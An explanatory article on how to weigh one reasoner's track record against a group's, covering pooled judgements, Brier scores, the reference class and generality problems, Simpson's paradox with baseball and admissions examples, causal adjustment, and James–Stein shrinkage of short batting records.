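# Weighing One Reasoner's Track Record Against a Group's

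## Class averages, pooled judgements and individual records

How to weigh one reasoner's track record against a group's is a problem in epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief), statistics and forecasting research. It comes up whenever somebody has to decide how far to trust a doctor, an economist or an AI system and also has figures on a group, such as other doctors, the rest of a panel or everyone who entered the same forecasting tournament. A reasoner's *track record* is the scored outcomes of their past judgements, together with the number and kind of questions they answered, because getting 70% right on ten easy questions is very different from getting 70% right on a thousand hard ones.

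"The group's record" can mean two things, and people switch between them without noticing. One is the *class average*, the mean accuracy of the group's members taken one by one. The other is the record of the *pooled judgement*, the single answer that results from combining the members' answers by vote, average, median or market price.

Take eleven people who answer yes/no questions independently, so that one person's mistake on a question gives no clue to whether the others have gone wrong on it too. Each is right 60% of the time, so the class average is 60%. Now let them vote. The majority is right whenever at least six of the eleven are:

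P(majority right) = Σ (11 choose k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), summed over k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.753

If eleven people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel and a majority vote is right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copied the eleventh, the vote would be right 60% of the time. In a second group, one member has a long record of being right 70% of the time, and the other ten are slightly worse, at 59% each. The class average is still 60%, and the majority is still right about 75% of the time. The strong member is therefore ten points better than the class average and about five points worse than the pooled judgement, so whether she is better than the group depends on which of the two she is compared with.

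The class average is evidence about each member's accuracy. Someone who meets one of the original eleven and knows nothing else about her should put her accuracy at 60%, and after she has answered a few questions, should blend that average with her own short record. Unlike a class average, a pooled judgement answers tonight's question, so it can conflict with her answer. If the panel votes "yes" and she answers "no", a listener has to decide what to do about the disagreement.

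Mixing these up leads to bad inferences in both directions. Someone who dismisses a panel's verdict because its members are right only 60% of the time is treating a class average as the accuracy of the pool. It is also a mistake to rely on any doctor who sits on a panel because the panel is right three times in four, since that figure measures the pool's accuracy, not each doctor's.

### Deference and discounting

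*Deference* means adopting another's judgement, wholly or in part, because of who gave it rather than the reasons offered. *Discounting* means giving someone's judgement less weight than it would otherwise get, without necessarily believing the opposite. A patient who accepts a diagnosis without following the explanation defers to the doctor. If the patient then learns that the clinic often gets this disease wrong, and becomes less confident in the diagnosis, they are discounting it.

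In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip surveys a dispute over what he calls the strong view, on which a lay person facing identifiable experts should set their own assessment aside entirely and believe what the experts say. The usual argument for it concedes that an ideal reasoner might give the experts a lot of weight and their own assessment a little. But real people overrate themselves and tend to give their own view too much weight, so they may do better by giving it none. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that when an expert says something obviously absurd, a listener following the strong view has set aside the very beliefs that would expose the absurdity. Worsnip thinks her objection has more force against a single expert than against a near-consensus, since it is hard to imagine most genuine experts endorsing something absurd. That seems right, and it means the case for *total* deference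 depends on whether the source is one person or many, even where both deserve a lot of weight.

Before people can defer to someone reliable, they have to find out who is reliable, which is difficult. Worsnip distinguishes people whom the public regards as experts from people who have a record of being right. Expert status is easy to observe, but misinformed people can have it. A good record is a much better reason to defer, but checking it requires some way of learning the truth apart from the expert's word, and a person who can do that has less need of the expert. Forecasts partly avoid this problem because, for example, everyone can check in December whether a government has fallen that year, even though hardly anyone could have worked it out in January.

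### Scoring probabilities

Counting right and wrong answers works for yes/no questions. A forecaster who gives probabilities needs a different score, because "70% chance of rain" is neither right nor wrong when the day turns out dry. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, began from the complaint that meteorologists had argued over verification for more than half a century, in large part because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now carries his name, in its common form, is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

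Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on Monday and 30% on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.065. If it had also rained on Tuesday, that day's squared gap would have been 0.49 and the score 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50%.

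*Calibration* is something else. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, the events they call 20% likely about 20% of the time, and so on. Wilson, in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, keeps the two apart in his teaching slides for meteorologists: the Brier score comes under accuracy, and a separate diagram covers calibration, which meteorologists call "reliability". (Philosophers use that word for a tendency to get things right, as the rest of this section does.)

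Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated but differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose it rains on fifty days out of a hundred. One forecaster says 50% every morning. Another says 90% on fifty mornings, and it rains on forty-five of them; she says 10% on the other fifty, and it rains on five. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, and only the second forecaster's predictions help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Good calibration alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer one person to a group.

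### The reference class problem

When a reasoner has little or no record, the obvious substitute is a class average. A *reference class* is the set of people or cases whose frequencies one uses to estimate a chance for one member, and everyone belongs to many. An economist who forecasts the election in the country where she grew up is a forecaster, an economist, an economist speaking outside economics, and a native of that country. The average accuracy of these classes may differ a lot, so the estimate can depend heavily on which one is used.

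Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, borrow an example about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and ten of them paid. Ten of the attendees were Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid; three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he paid is 1% if one goes by attendees, 90% by scouts and 67% by Canadians. (Taken literally, the counts give Alfred away. He is the only person in both groups, and nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians fit into ten payers only if he is one of them. The example needs an extra payer or two to work as intended.)

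A narrower class resembles the individual more closely, but a class narrowed far enough contains no data. Roth and Tolbert give the example of a life insurer who wants to know Alice's chance of dying this year. If the insurer considers only past customers identical to Alice in every way, it will find none. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, advised the compromise of using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

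That is decent practical advice, but it doesn't produce a number for Alfred. Neither the scouts nor the Canadians contain the other group, and nobody has statistics on people who are both. Reliability is also a matter of degree. Three Canadians are too small a sample, ten scouts are only slightly better, and the thousand attendees give a firm figure that has little to do with Alfred in particular. Giving up the idea that probabilities are frequencies doesn't help either. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rival accounts of probability face versions of the same problem. So no choice of class is neutral, and anyone who quotes a class average for an individual has made a choice that someone else could contest.

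Some choices of class are still plainly worse than others. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident from the life of John Hope Franklin, a black historian who belonged to a Washington club where most of the attendants were black and few of the members were. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If she was reasoning from frequencies, she may have had the frequency about right. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so she could have seen a far better class to put him in. A class average is a bad guide when it leaves out something that would change the figure and that the listener already knows or could see by looking.

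Roth and Tolbert's own contribution is more hopeful. They consider models that assign probabilities to many people at once, such as a hospital's estimates of which patients will need readmission. They call a model consistent with a reference class if its average prediction over the class is within a small margin of the actual rate. Two models could pass this test on every class anyone has thought to check and still disagree about many patients. But the patients they disagree about form a new class. Suppose that for 500 such patients one model's predictions average 70% and the other's average 40%, and that 66% of the patients are readmitted. The 40% model has failed on that class, and its makers have to correct it. Repeating the procedure can remove large disagreements over large numbers of people, but it doesn't settle the right figure for any one patient.

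The same method should work for a person and a panel. If they have disagreed two hundred times, anyone can count how often each was right on those questions, and that count is better evidence of who will be right in their next disagreement than either side's overall record. The method doesn't work if they have disagreed only once, because a single case is too little evidence.

### The generality problem

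A reasoner with a long record of her own doesn't escape these problems, even though the figures are about her and not about a class she belongs to. Epistemologists have spent decades on the reason, starting from *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998) point out in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that reliability is a kind of tendency, which a single judgement can't have because it happens only once. Only a repeatable *type* of judgement can be reliable, and each single judgement belongs to countless types.

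In their example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. Smith formed this belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Smith also judged that a tree was a maple from its maple-like look, which is more reliable still. And Smith identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which generally goes badly, although this obstruction was a transparent window. All three descriptions are true of the same event. Which one determines how much we should trust Smith's belief?

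An analyst in Smith's place might predict that a certain country will not have a coup this year. She might have been right on 80% of political questions, 60% of questions about coups, and 90% of her ten questions about that region. Anyone who quotes one of these figures as "her track record" has already decided what type of judgement she is making now.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* presents the difficulty as a dilemma due to Feldman. If the type is described too narrowly, it covers a single judgement, and its reliability is perfect if that judgement was true and nil if it was not. If the type is described too widely, good and bad judgements are rated equally reliable. According to the encyclopedia, no solution has won wide acceptance.

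*Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* (Bishop, 2009) shows that this difficulty affects every theory of justification, not just one. Suppose you know that a friend is highly reliable about American history, and you believe her when she tells you that Lincoln was the sixteenth president. Whatever theory of justification you hold, your belief is surely justified, and your reason for it is her reliability. But you have also deferred to whoever was standing closest to you, which is a hopeless way to learn history. You need some reason to judge your belief by the first description of what you did rather than the second.

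Bishop's other case shows the problem with letting people choose how to classify their own beliefs. Paula balances her checkbook from noon until 4:55, doing a few thousand simple sums. Between 4:55 and five, she forms some absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends them on the ground that they belong to a highly reliable type, the beliefs she formed between noon and five. Nobody would accept this argument from Paula, but the same mistake is harder to spot when a pundit supports a forecast on a hard question by citing an excellent overall record earned mostly on easy ones.

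Several of the replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* can be read as advice about records. James Beebe first groups judgements that come from the same method of processing information, then takes the broadest class within that group that no relevant division splits into parts of differing reliability. The analyst would therefore divide her record by region, topic and time horizon until further divisions made no difference to her accuracy. Critics reply that the dividing may not lead to a single class, or may continue until each class contains only true beliefs or only false ones. This matters in practice when the record is short, because with enough ways to divide twenty answers, some division will separate the hits from the misses by luck.

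Alvin Goldman, the founder of modern reliabilism, is more relaxed. He imagines Henry watching his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique. Henry can conclude that her technique is fairly reliable without being able to say exactly what it is. But this helps him predict her next shot only if it is like the earlier ones, and not if she moves back ten metres. A forecaster's track record has the same limit when the forecaster turns to an unfamiliar kind of question.

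Anyone using a track record must also choose how far back to look. According to the encyclopedia, Matthew Frise observed that a process can be more reliable in one period than in another. Weather forecasts, for example, are better now than they were twenty years ago, so a record that covers the whole period underestimates the reliability of tomorrow's forecast. People also improve or get worse. Using only a forecaster's last fifty answers excludes the years when her ability was different, but it leaves a much smaller sample.

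## A specialist who beats a panel on every kind of question and trails it overall

Dividing a record by type of question can reverse a comparison between two reasoners. Wikipedia's *Simpson's paradox* credits a well-known baseball example to the mathematician Ken Ross. A batting average is a player's hits divided by his at-bats (roughly, his completed attempts to hit), so it is a track record with a known number of attempts. The example compares Derek Jeter of the New York Yankees with David Justice of the Atlanta Braves, and the statistics site Baseball-Reference has the counts for both.

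| | 1995 | 1996 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeter | 12 of 48 (.250) | 183 of 582 (.314) | 195 of 630 (.310) |
| Justice | 104 of 411 (.253) | 45 of 140 (.321) | 149 of 551 (.270) |

Justice had a better batting average than Jeter in both 1995 and 1996, but Jeter's average over the two years together was about .040 higher. Both men hit better in 1996. Jeter had 92% of his two-year at-bats that year, while Justice, who played only 40 games in 1996 according to Baseball-Reference, had 75% of his in 1995. Each man's combined average is therefore close to his average for the year he batted more, which was Jeter's better year and Justice's worse one. Justice also led in 1997, .329 to .291, but the table in LibreTexts' *Beware of Simpsons Paradox* still has Jeter ahead over the three years, .300 to .298.

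These figures illustrate the arithmetic but are a poor basis for judging the players. Jeter had only 48 at-bats in 1995, and one more hit would have raised his average to .271, above Justice's. The figures are also split by calendar year, which isn't a kind of task. *Simpson's Paradox*, from the Society for American Baseball Research (SABR), has a 1983 case that divides at-bats by playing surface. Ken Griffey outhit Damaso Garcia on grass, .296 to .240, and on artificial turf, .373 to .342. Garcia still finished the season ahead, .307 to .306, because both hit far better on turf, where Garcia had 65% of his at-bats and Griffey had 13%. Luck may have mattered here too, since two fewer hits on turf would have cost Griffey his lead there. But he had 399 at-bats on grass, where he led by 56 points, and the surface plausibly affects how hard it is to get a hit.

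A *Simpson reversal* is a comparison that goes one way in every subgroup and the other way in the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the observation to papers by Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Yule in 1903. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who discussed it in a short 1951 paper. In his example, half the treated patients recover and so do half the untreated ones, which makes the treatment look useless. But treated patients do better than untreated ones among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The advantage disappears in the total because women recover less often than men and make up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones. According to Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, Simpson didn't call this a paradox; others attached the word to his name in the 1970s.

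### The weights behind the totals

Suppose a specialist and a panel work in the same field. People tend to bring hard questions to the specialist and easy ones to the panel. Each has answered 500 questions, and the panel is scored on its pooled judgement.

| | Hard questions | Easy questions | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 240 of 400 (60%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 335 (67%) |
| Panel | 50 of 100 (50%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 410 (82%) |

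The specialist is ten points better on hard questions, five points better on easy ones and fifteen points worse overall. Each total is a weighted average of the two accuracies beside it, and the weights are the shares of hard and easy questions:

Specialist: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 48% + 19% = 67%

Panel: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 10% + 72% = 82%

Those shares are the *case mix*. The panel leads by fifteen points only because it received a larger share of easy questions. With the panel's mix and her own accuracies, the specialist would score 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88%, which is 21 points above her actual total and six above the panel's. If the panel had her mix, it would score 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, nine points below her 67%.

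A *standardised record* is a record recomputed as if every reasoner had faced the same mix of cases. With half the questions hard and half easy, the specialist would score 77.5% and the panel 70%.

An even mix isn't special here. Let w be the share of hard questions in any mix that both sides face. The specialist's lead, in percentage points, is then

w × (60 − 50) + (1 − w) × (95 − 90) = 5 + 5w

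which is 5 when every question is easy, 10 when every question is hard, and somewhere in between for any other mix. The same reasoning works for any number of categories. With a common mix, the difference between the totals is a weighted average of the differences within the categories, and an average of positive numbers can't be negative. So if one side leads in every category, it also leads in the total whenever both sides have the same case mix. With different mixes the argument fails at its first step, because the two totals no longer share a set of weights.

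The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the matching result from the statisticians Dennis Lindley, Melvin Novick and Yashaswini Mittal. A reversal can occur only if the category is associated with both the treatment and success. Here, hard questions must go disproportionately to one side and lower its overall accuracy. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, prove that each side's own accuracy must also differ between the categories. If the specialist's accuracy in her worst category were higher than the panel's in its best, the panel could not have the higher overall accuracy, whatever the mix of questions. But her 60% on hard questions is well below the panel's 90% on easy ones, so a reversal is still possible.

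When the specialist and the panel are compared on the same mix of questions, whichever does better in every category also does better overall, but the size of the advantage can still mislead. Some fields compare success rates by the odds ratio, the odds of success on one side divided by the odds on the other. The specialist's odds of being right are 1.5 times the panel's on hard questions and 2.1 times on easy ones. On the even mix they are 1.48 times the panel's, lower than in either category. I. J. Good and Mittal showed that, even with equal mixes, an overall odds ratio can fall outside the range of the category ratios, while an overall difference in percentage points always stays within the range of the category differences. Differences are therefore the safer way to report a standardised comparison.

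The encyclopedia cites simulations by Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman in which reversals turned up in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. That is reassuring only if real tables resemble random ones. People don't send questions to specialists at random, though, and sending the hard ones to whoever is best at them produces reversals.

### Which figure should guide trust

A listener who knows what kind of question she has should use the record for that kind. The specialist leads by 60% to 50% on hard questions and by 95% to 90% on easy ones, so she should ask the specialist in either case. The totals of 67% and 82% are irrelevant to her, just as a surgeon's overall death rate is irrelevant to a patient who knows which operation he needs and can look up the surgeon's results for it.

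If the listener can't tell which kind of question she has, she needs a standardised record, weighted by how likely she thinks each kind is. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that her question is hard, the specialist's chance of getting it right is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 95% = 84.5%, and the panel's is 78%. An even mix is a reasonable default for a published table, whose readers will have all sorts of questions, but for one reader it is only a guess about what she will ask.

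In this example the choice of mix affects only the size of the specialist's lead, because she is better at both kinds of question. The choice matters much more when the specialist is better at one kind and the panel at the other. If the panel were right on 97% of easy questions instead of 90%, the specialist would have the higher overall accuracy only if more than a sixth of the questions were hard. Two honest analysts could then standardise the same records to different mixes and recommend different advisers, so the accuracies for each kind of question are worth publishing along with any single figure.

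Using the raw totals to bet on a question that either side might answer can guarantee a loss, which is worse than inaccuracy. Suppose Tom uses them to give the specialist a 67% chance of answering tonight's question correctly and the panel an 82% chance. He holds a ticket that pays a dollar if the specialist is right. He values it at 67 cents and a similar ticket on the panel at 82, so he pays 15 cents to swap. He then learns that the question is hard. He now values the specialist's ticket at 60 cents and the panel's at 50, so he pays ten cents to swap back. Tom has the ticket he started with and 25 cents less. If the question had turned out to be easy, the second swap would have cost five cents and he would have lost 20 in total, so he loses either way. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, prove a general link between Simpson reversals and ways of combining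 categories that guarantee a loss.

The raw totals have a legitimate use. Suppose someone draws one old answer at random from the specialist's file and another from the panel's, and Tom can bet on either one being correct. He should bet on the panel's answer, which has an 82% chance of being correct, even though he would bet on the specialist's if he knew that both questions were hard, or knew that both were easy.

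The statistician Colin Blyth argued in 1972 that bets like this cast doubt on the *sure-thing principle*, a rule from the decision theorist Leonard Savage. Under this rule, if you would prefer an option on learning that some event had happened, and also on learning that it hadn't, you should prefer it without knowing which. The computer scientist Judea Pearl limits the rule to choices that don't alter the chances of the event. Tom's choice of file does alter them, since the question has a 20% chance of being hard if he bets on the panel's file and an 80% chance if he bets on the specialist's. But tonight's question is equally hard whomever he asks, so Pearl's version of the rule applies and Tom should ask the specialist.

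### When the total is the better guide

A finer breakdown can also mislead, although in the examples so far the subgroups have been right and the totals misleading. Between 1992 and 2002 the average score of American students on the verbal SAT, a college admission test, rose from 501 to 516. But in a table the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, the average fell in every grade band, including from 619 to 607 for students with an A+ average and from 486 to 479 for those with a B average. Schools had probably begun to grade more generously, which moved the best B students into the A band. They were weaker than the students already there, so the average fell in both bands. A reader who trusted the bands over the total would wrongly conclude that students were getting worse.

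The same thing can happen to a panel. Keep every number in the table of the specialist and the panel, but change the story. Both now receive 500 questions at random from the same stream, and "easy" means that the answerer found a relevant document in the archives before answering. The panel's members search hard and find one for 400 questions. The specialist makes a quick search and finds one for 100. Suppose the questions were really of three sorts:

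| | Specialist | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Document anyone would find (100 questions) | 95 right | 95 right |
| Document that takes a thorough search (300 questions) | 190 right | 265 right |
| No document exists (100 questions) | 50 right | 50 right |

The specialist is no better than the panel at anything, and she scores 25 points lower on the 300 questions that need a thorough search for documents. Because she doesn't find those documents, all 300 questions go into her "hard" category, where she gets many of them right and raises her average to 60%. The panel does find them, so the same questions go into its "easy" category and lower its average there, because they are a little harder than the ones anyone could do. Its "hard" category contains only the questions without documents. The specialist therefore leads by 60% to 50% on hard questions and 95% to 90% on easy ones, and anyone who relies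 on those figures will choose the worse adviser. The totals, 67% for the specialist and 82% for the panel, are the correct guide. Standardising to an even mix of hard and easy questions would wrongly put the specialist ahead again.

No statistical test on the counts in the original table could distinguish the two stories. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay note that Simpson's own paper put the same numbers into two different contexts. The difference that matters is how the categories came about. In the original story, the difficulty of a question influenced both who answered it and whether the answer was right. A common cause like this is a *confounder*, and its influence has to be removed. In the archive story, the answerer's own conduct influenced which category a question fell into, and the category influenced the answer. The category is therefore a *mediator*, a step between the answerer and the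 result. Removing its influence leaves out part of what makes the panel good.

Pearl's *back-door criterion* states when a set of categories is suitable for adjustment. None of them may be a consequence of the thing under comparison (here, who answers), and together they must block every path by which a common cause could link it to the outcome. When the categories meet both conditions, the following formula gives the chance of a right answer if somebody deliberately takes a question to the specialist:

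P(right | do(ask specialist)) = Σ P(right | specialist, kind k) × P(kind k), summed over all kinds k

The word "do" means that we choose the specialist, rather than learn that a question went to her, which would suggest that it was hard. The right-hand side is her standardised record, weighted by the mix of questions in the population. So standardising has a causal justification, but only if the causal account of the categories is true.

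The two stories are easy to confuse where reasoners choose their own questions. Charpentier warns that a hospital can rise in a league table by admitting fewer serious cases. A forecaster can do the same by skipping questions that look difficult. Their conduct affects their records, as the panel's did in the archive story. But avoiding a hard question doesn't make it easier, and a patient turned away by one hospital is just as ill at the next. Severity came before the choice, so a fair comparison should adjust for it. Charpentier adds that nurses who mainly look after the sickest patients will see more deaths through no fault of their own, and mentions Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse whose conviction for murdering patients was later overturned. By contrast, the panel in the archive story made the questions it was given easier to answer.

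Splitting the data by a mediator can also be legitimate when the question concerns only one of the routes by which a cause acts. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted a larger share of male than female applicants to its graduate programmes. The six departments that Charpentier tabulates admitted 44.5% of the men who applied and 30.4% of the women. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, so the reversal is only partial. Half the men, but only 7% of the women, had applied to the two departments that admitted most of their applicants. If both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as all applicants together, the rates would have been about 39% for men and 43% for women.

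An applicant's sex may influence which department she chooses, which would make the department a mediator. The Stanford Encyclopedia still defends comparing admission rates within each department, because the charge was that admissions committees treated women worse than men with similar applications. The overall gap would be relevant to someone asking why women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Someone choosing an adviser rarely needs this distinction, because she wants the right answer and usually doesn't care whether it comes from thorough searching or clever reasoning.

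### Splitting the record again

If dividing a record once can reverse a comparison, dividing it again might reverse it back. In the original story, the specialist was right on 240 of 400 hard questions (60%) and the panel on 50 of 100 (50%). Suppose these questions are divided again by how far ahead the answerer had to predict. On questions about the coming month, the panel was right on 40 of 50 (80%) and the specialist on 230 of 300 (77%). On questions about later dates, the panel was right on 10 of 50 (20%) and the specialist on 10 of 100 (10%). The panel did better on both kinds of hard question. A critic could conclude that any comparison can be reversed by finding another way to divide the data, and that track records therefore can't show who is better.

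The usual reply is that a division counts only if it is relevant to accuracy and causally prior to the judgement. This excludes many misleading divisions, such as by whether the answer turned out to be right or whether the answerer found a document. Dividing by a coin toss is harmless in principle, because the specialist and the panel each have the same underlying accuracy for heads as for tails, and Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay's result then rules out a reversal. In a short record, luck can still produce one. It is sensible to choose the categories before looking at the scores, and to distrust any category with only a handful of answers.

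But the reply doesn't rule out dividing the questions by date, because how far ahead a question looks is relevant to accuracy and is fixed before anyone answers. If the figures hold up, the critic has found something important, and the listener should take her hard questions to the panel. The Stanford Encyclopedia concedes that people usually can't be sure they have accounted for every confounder, so the possibility of repeated reversals is a real difficulty for anyone acting on non-experimental records. A standardised record can therefore mislead if its categories leave out a relevant factor.

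A much better remedy is to have both sides answer the same questions. If the specialist and the panel answer the same 500, any division by features of the questions gives them identical case mixes, even a division nobody has thought of. By the result about equal mixes, no such division can put the overall loser ahead in every part. The specialist may still be better at some kinds of question and the panel at others, which is useful to know. When it isn't practical for both to answer every question, assigning questions at random gives them nearly the same mix, with chance imbalances that shrink as the number of questions grows. The critic's worry is therefore serious for records that the two sides accumulated separately, but much less serious for a test designed to compare them.

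New data can also change a comparison when the categories stay the same. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that as answers accumulate, a reversal can appear, vanish, reappear in the opposite direction and vanish again, in an endless cycle. They construct a sequence of tables that behaves this way, but don't claim that ordinary records do. If each side's accuracy on each kind of question and its mix of questions both stabilize, the comparisons will eventually stop changing unless two of the figures are exactly tied. Endless switching therefore requires the underlying conditions to keep changing. That is possible for forecasters, whose subject matter changes, but it is no reason to expect a reversal to disappear with time.

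### How people read such tables

In a survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues asked university students whether a higher ratio in each of two groups guarantees a higher ratio when the groups are combined. Only 12% correctly answered that it guarantees nothing either way.

Scholars disagree about why the mistake is so natural. Pearl argues that people read the figures causally, taking "treated patients recover more often" to mean that giving the treatment would make recovery more likely. Under that reading their instinct is sound, because a treatment that helps both men and women must help people overall, unless it changes who is a man and who is a woman. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reply with a marble example in which nothing causes the colors. In each of two bags, a larger share of the big marbles than of the small ones is red. Anyone who pours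 both bags into a box and finds that the small marbles now have the larger share of red will still be surprised. According to the encyclopedia, the example is plausible but doesn't identify the faulty step in people's reasoning.

The marbles seem to show that the surprise doesn't come only from causal thinking, but they don't help us decide which figure to use. Pearl's analysis is hard to do without for that decision, because the archive story and the original story have the same table but require opposite choices. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay reject his account of the surprise, but they agree that sorting out these cases takes causal concepts as well as statistics. They add that even for the same data in the same context, the right table may depend on what someone wants to know.

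Experiments suggest that supplying the missing information is not enough. According to the encyclopedia, Klaus Fiedler and colleagues (2003) found that people generally struggle to take account of a third variable, even with conspicuous cues that it matters. Other studies found that statistical training, strong motivation and an explicit causal model all help. A reader who sees overall scores of 67% for the specialist and 82% for the panel may therefore still prefer the panel, even with the breakdown by difficulty printed directly underneath. Publishing the standardised figures as well, 77.5% for the specialist and 70% for the panel, would save her from weighting the categories herself, provided that whoever computed them was right about where the categories came from.

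## Predicting eighteen baseball players from short records

Standardising records makes comparisons fairer, but a short record still contains little data. The statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used batting records about as short as Derek Jeter's 48 at-bats in 1995 to study how far to adjust an individual's average toward the group's.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used the batting averages of eighteen major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of 1970 to predict how each would hit over the rest of the season, about 370 more at-bats per player. They chose Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh because they wanted one unusually good hitter in the sample, expecting their method to do worse with an extreme case. The other seventeen were all the players whom the New York Times reported with exactly 45 at-bats on 26 April or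 3 May. Efron and Morris retold the case for general readers in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (Scientific American, 1977).

The eighteen early averages had a mean of .265, which is the class average. The obvious prediction is that each player will go on hitting as he has so far. Efron and Morris compared it with the James–Stein estimate, which here moves every player's early average 79% of the way towards .265. Statisticians call such a move *shrinkage*. Six of the eighteen show what it did:

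| | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Frank Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Jay Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Ron Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Max Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Efron and Morris measured the errors on a scale transformed so that luck affects every player's figure about equally. The raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56 and the James–Stein estimates 5.01, a reduction of 71%. The James–Stein estimate was closer than the raw average for fifteen of the eighteen players. Three years earlier, the statistician John Tukey had told a conference that methods like this would never reduce the error by more than ten percent in practice.

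In ordinary batting averages, the typical miss (the square root of the mean squared error) was about 65 points, or thousandths, for the raw averages and 35 for the James–Stein estimates. Predicting the class average of .265 for every player would have given a typical miss of 37, so nearly all of the improvement came from the class average.

### Why extreme short records mislead

A short record reflects both ability and luck. If a player's true chance of a hit is .265, his average over 45 at-bats will have a standard deviation (the typical distance of values from their mean) of 66 points (Efron 2010, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*). The early averages of the eighteen players had a standard deviation of about 70 points, so eighteen players of identical ability would have differed almost as much. Over the rest of the season, when many more at-bats reduced the effect of luck,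 the standard deviation was only 38 points.

The players at the top of the early list were there partly because they were good and partly because they had been lucky. They were still good afterwards, but there was no reason to expect their luck to continue. All eight players who began above .265 hit less well afterwards, and nine of the ten who began below it improved. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people chosen for an extreme result to be less extreme on a second measurement. It happens because choosing extreme results favours people whose luck pushed them in that direction.

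Regression to the mean works in both directions in time. The three best hitters over the rest of the year, Clemente, Munson and George Scott, averaged .322 between them, but they had averaged .267 in their first 45 at-bats. So nothing needs to pull players towards the average, and the regression can't be an effect of early success making them complacent or early failure making them try harder.

A true .300 hitter will average .300 over many sets of 45 at-bats, so his record is an unbiased measure of his ability. It doesn't follow that players with a .300 record are .300 hitters on average, though people who trust the raw record often reason as if it did. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, connect this with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton's insight that the line that best predicts records from abilities differs from the line that best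 predicts abilities from records. A listener deciding whom to trust has the record and wants the ability, so she needs the second line, which is flatter and pulls every extreme record towards the average.

### How much weight the class average deserves

Suppose the members of a group have true accuracies that average m, with a standard deviation of s. One member has answered n questions. We want to estimate her true accuracy by giving her own record a weight w and the class average the rest:

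estimate = w × (her record) + (1 − w) × m

This estimate can go wrong in two ways. Her record contains luck, and a share w of that luck gets into the estimate. She also differs from the average member, and the estimate leaves out a share 1 − w of that difference. Call the variance of the luck L (a variance is a standard deviation squared). Luck is unrelated to ability, so the two sources of error simply add:

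expected squared error = w² × L + (1 − w)² × s²

The error is smallest when w = s² / (s² + L). Her own record should therefore count for more when members differ a lot and less when luck has a large effect.

For right-or-wrong answers, L depends on the number of questions. A member with true accuracy p has a luck variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the average of this over the whole group is (m(1 − m) − s²)/n. Putting that in place of L gives w = n/(n + k), and the estimate becomes

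estimate = (k × m + successes) / (k + n), where k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

The formula treats her as if she had answered k extra questions and got a share m of them right. When her real record reaches k questions, it gets half the weight in the estimate.

If a group of forecasters is right 60% of the time on average, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, k is 0.24/0.0025 − 1 = 95. A member who has been right on 16 of 20 questions has a raw record of 80%, but an estimated accuracy of (57 + 16)/115, or about 63%. If the standard deviation is 15 points instead, k is about 9.7 and the estimate rises to about 73%.

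| Standard deviation of true accuracy | 16 right out of 20 | 160 right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points (k = 95) | 63% | 74% |
| 15 points (k ≈ 9.7) | 73% | 79% |

All four cells start from a raw record of 80%. How much the group matters depends on the length of the record and on how alike the members are, so a listener who knows only the 80% and the 60% can't tell how much weight to give the group.

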